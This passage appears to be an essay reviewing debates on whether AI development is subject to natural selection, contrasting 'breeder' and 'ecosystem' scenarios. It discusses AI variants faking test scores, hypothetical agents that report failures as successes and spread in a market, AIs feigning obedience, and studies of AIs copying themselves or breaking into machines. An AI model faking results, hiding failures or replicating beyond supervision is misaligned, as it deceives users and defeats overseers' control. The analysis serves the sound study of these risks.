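The first premise is easy to accept because, as Hendrycks points out, it requires only that versions resemble each other, not that they literally reproduce. Web browsers evolved in this sense when rivals imitated Chrome's features. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) goes further, using simulations to argue that selection can work even if nothing reproduces.

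The second premise is more doubtful. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agents not to break the law and another telling them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they tend to do better, and other companies have to follow or lose business, so one careful developer can't solve the problem. But this outcome depends on customers and courts failing to make lawbreaking unprofitable, and Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination could prevent the competition.

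The third premise relies on how altruism usually evolves. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, or partners who can return the favour. AIs would not be related to us, and those that surpassed us at everything might gain little from our help. Hendrycks adds that many AI generations could pass in minutes, leaving people little time to react.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. In their view, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise uses the minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, while his third draws on what blind selection does in the wild. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding.

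Boudry and Friederich consider AIs domesticated if people control their reproduction. As long as people decide which AIs to develop and release, they can select against dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could select AIs for lethality. They also accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion, that the result could be very dangerous if AIs "go feral" and compete to copy themselves without human supervision.

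An AI that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because the AI would need a selfish motive to pretend. Their reply holds for deliberate scheming, but selection can also favour deceptive behaviour that has no motive. In Harris's model, programs design their descendants while people decide how much computing power each program gets. If real usefulness and success at deceiving the evaluators both add to a program's fitness, evolution favours both, even though people control reproduction.

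Harris suggests rewarding performance on a well-defined task instead of relying on human judgment. Agents would then gain nothing by charming a judge, but the test itself could still be faulty, as SpreadsheetBench's original grader was.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between a "breeder" scenario, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, where selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. They warn that selfish replication then reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

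Unlike Boudry and Friederich, researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. According to their institute's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers selected traits that had no effect on their ability to control the animals, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, which may help the AIs escape control. Any imperfect control also favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The AIs wouldn't need to be cleverer than people, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

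Boudry replies that chess programs now far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can run commands and copy files. Boudry also expects an arms race with feral AIs to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and security software, which neither side has won. But *The Selfish Machine?* lists most computer viruses as replicators with no source of variation. Viruses may therefore be a poor guide to agents that rewrite their own code, although Boudry notes that some viruses do mutate.

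In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that evaluators can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answered that breeders had always worked this way, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a breeder's mistake with one dog does far less harm than a catastrophic AI failure could.

The reply also cites studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other machines to do so. This ability removes one obstacle to an ecosystem, though Müller and colleagues don't attribute it to evolution.

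Both sides want to keep self-replicating agents out of the wild, but they disagree about how close the danger is and how much precaution it justifies. Müller and colleagues think the possible collapse of society is reason enough to act before the evidence is complete. Boudry objects that excessive caution has also caused deaths, for example when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels.

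*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes five properties for regulators to check. The table applies them to a laboratory's archive, using the Darwin Gödel Machine as the example, and to a market where users copy the agents they like.

| Property | Laboratory archive | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can start copies of themselves | No, an outer program starts them | Usually not, because users make the copies |
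| Changes persist in later versions | Yes, in the code | Yes, in prompts, memories and code |
| Something produces variation | Agents rewrite their own code | Users, developers and sometimes agents make changes |
| Some versions spread more than others | Scores and the parent rule decide | Popularity decides |
| Agents can act on the outside world | Mostly through a command line during tests | Often through browsers, accounts and online services |

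### A laboratory's archive

Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI research is becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. Boudry is right about this case. The system's designers also wrote the rule for choosing parents and set the length of the run, and a variant can't make extra copies of itself by outwitting another.

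Hendrycks's first premise holds for the archive, but the second does not. Competition between companies might make a laboratory check its archive less carefully, but it doesn't determine which variant becomes the next parent.

The third premise has more support than the domestication reply suggests. The variant that faked a perfect score in the tool experiment became more likely to be chosen as a parent. This is selfish behaviour by Hendrycks's definition, since it helps the variant's code spread while working against the researchers' purpose. Boudry and Friederich say that the outcome of domestication depends on what the breeders want, but in the archive it depended on what the researchers measured. The researchers' control of reproduction still mattered, because they could stop building on that variant.

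### A market for agents

In a hypothetical market, honest agents solve 80% of their tasks and admit their failures. A few deceptive agents solve only 75% but report most of their failures as successes, so they appear to solve 95%. Each month, users replace their agents with copies of the two kinds, choosing each kind in proportion to its current share of the market multiplied by its apparent success rate.

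The ratio of deceptive to honest agents grows by a factor of 95/80, or about 1.19, each month. If deceptive agents start with 1% of the market, they outnumber honest ones after 27 months. An agent that solved 80% of its tasks and hid every failure would then displace those deceptive agents. Selection would have favoured both ability and deception, as in Harris's model.

Müller and colleagues think such open markets resemble an ecology, because copying is easy and many people influence what spreads. Boudry calls this breeding by many people, the process that produced most crops and dog breeds, and expects users' different tastes to make it less likely that one selfish type takes over.

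Differences in users' tastes may not help much if all users judge agents by what they can see. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful as a trait that could spread in many kinds of AI. Boudry attributes harmful products to people who want profit or an effective weapon, but nobody in this example wants hidden failures. Darwin's concept of unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to, describes the example better.

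The market still differs from a wild ecosystem because people can correct it. For example, an independent tester could publish the true success rates. While deceptive agents are rare, they would then decline if more than three quarters of users relied on those figures. If fewer users did, deceptive agents would keep spreading, but more slowly.

An agent that could earn money and rent its own servers, however, could spread even if no user liked it. Its fitness would then be its actual reproduction, as in nature. Rana and Singh propose forbidding agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. For this market, those limits would distinguish breeding from an ecosystem better than the number of people doing the selecting would.

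### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers whether humans and AI could come to evolve as a unit, as two microbes did when they stopped living separately and began to reproduce together. The cells of animals and plants descend from that pair. For humans and AI to become an individual in this sense, human-AI combinations would have to vary, reproduce as combinations and pass on their traits. Rainey describes three routes by which this could happen.

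- AI systems persist without reproducing, but change the conditions in which people evolve. Today's language models broadly fit this description.
- AIs form reproducing lineages of their own and enter partnerships with people.
- Children inherit AI systems based on those their parents used. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey's 2023 paper, suggests copying the contents of parents' devices to their children's.

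On the first route, people evolve in a changed environment, but the combination has no descendants. The other two routes could produce a new evolutionary individual.

The laboratory's archive doesn't qualify, because its agents have descendants but no human reproduces along with them. The market doesn't qualify either, because a user who switches agents carries on as before and the old agent can work with someone else.

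Rainey's example of a business comes closer. Companies compete, but they don't usually reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If an AI stored a company's knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit staff and recreate much of the original company. Competition might then favour companies whose copies resembled them most reliably, and those companies would tend to hire and keep people who followed the AI's routines. Franchises already copy businesses using manuals and training, so the AI would mainly make the copies more faithful.

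In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that growing dependence could lead selection to act on humans and AI together. People might not remain in charge of such a combination. The microbe that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar position even though they created AI.

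Rainey calls this analysis speculative, and dependence alone is not evidence that a major transition is happening. *The evolution of AI* notes that trends resembling such a transition, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution. The family route would also be slow, because selection would need many human generations, and people would redesign the AI many times in that period. A company can open a new branch within months, so if such combinations do appear, they seem more likely to appear in businesses than in families.
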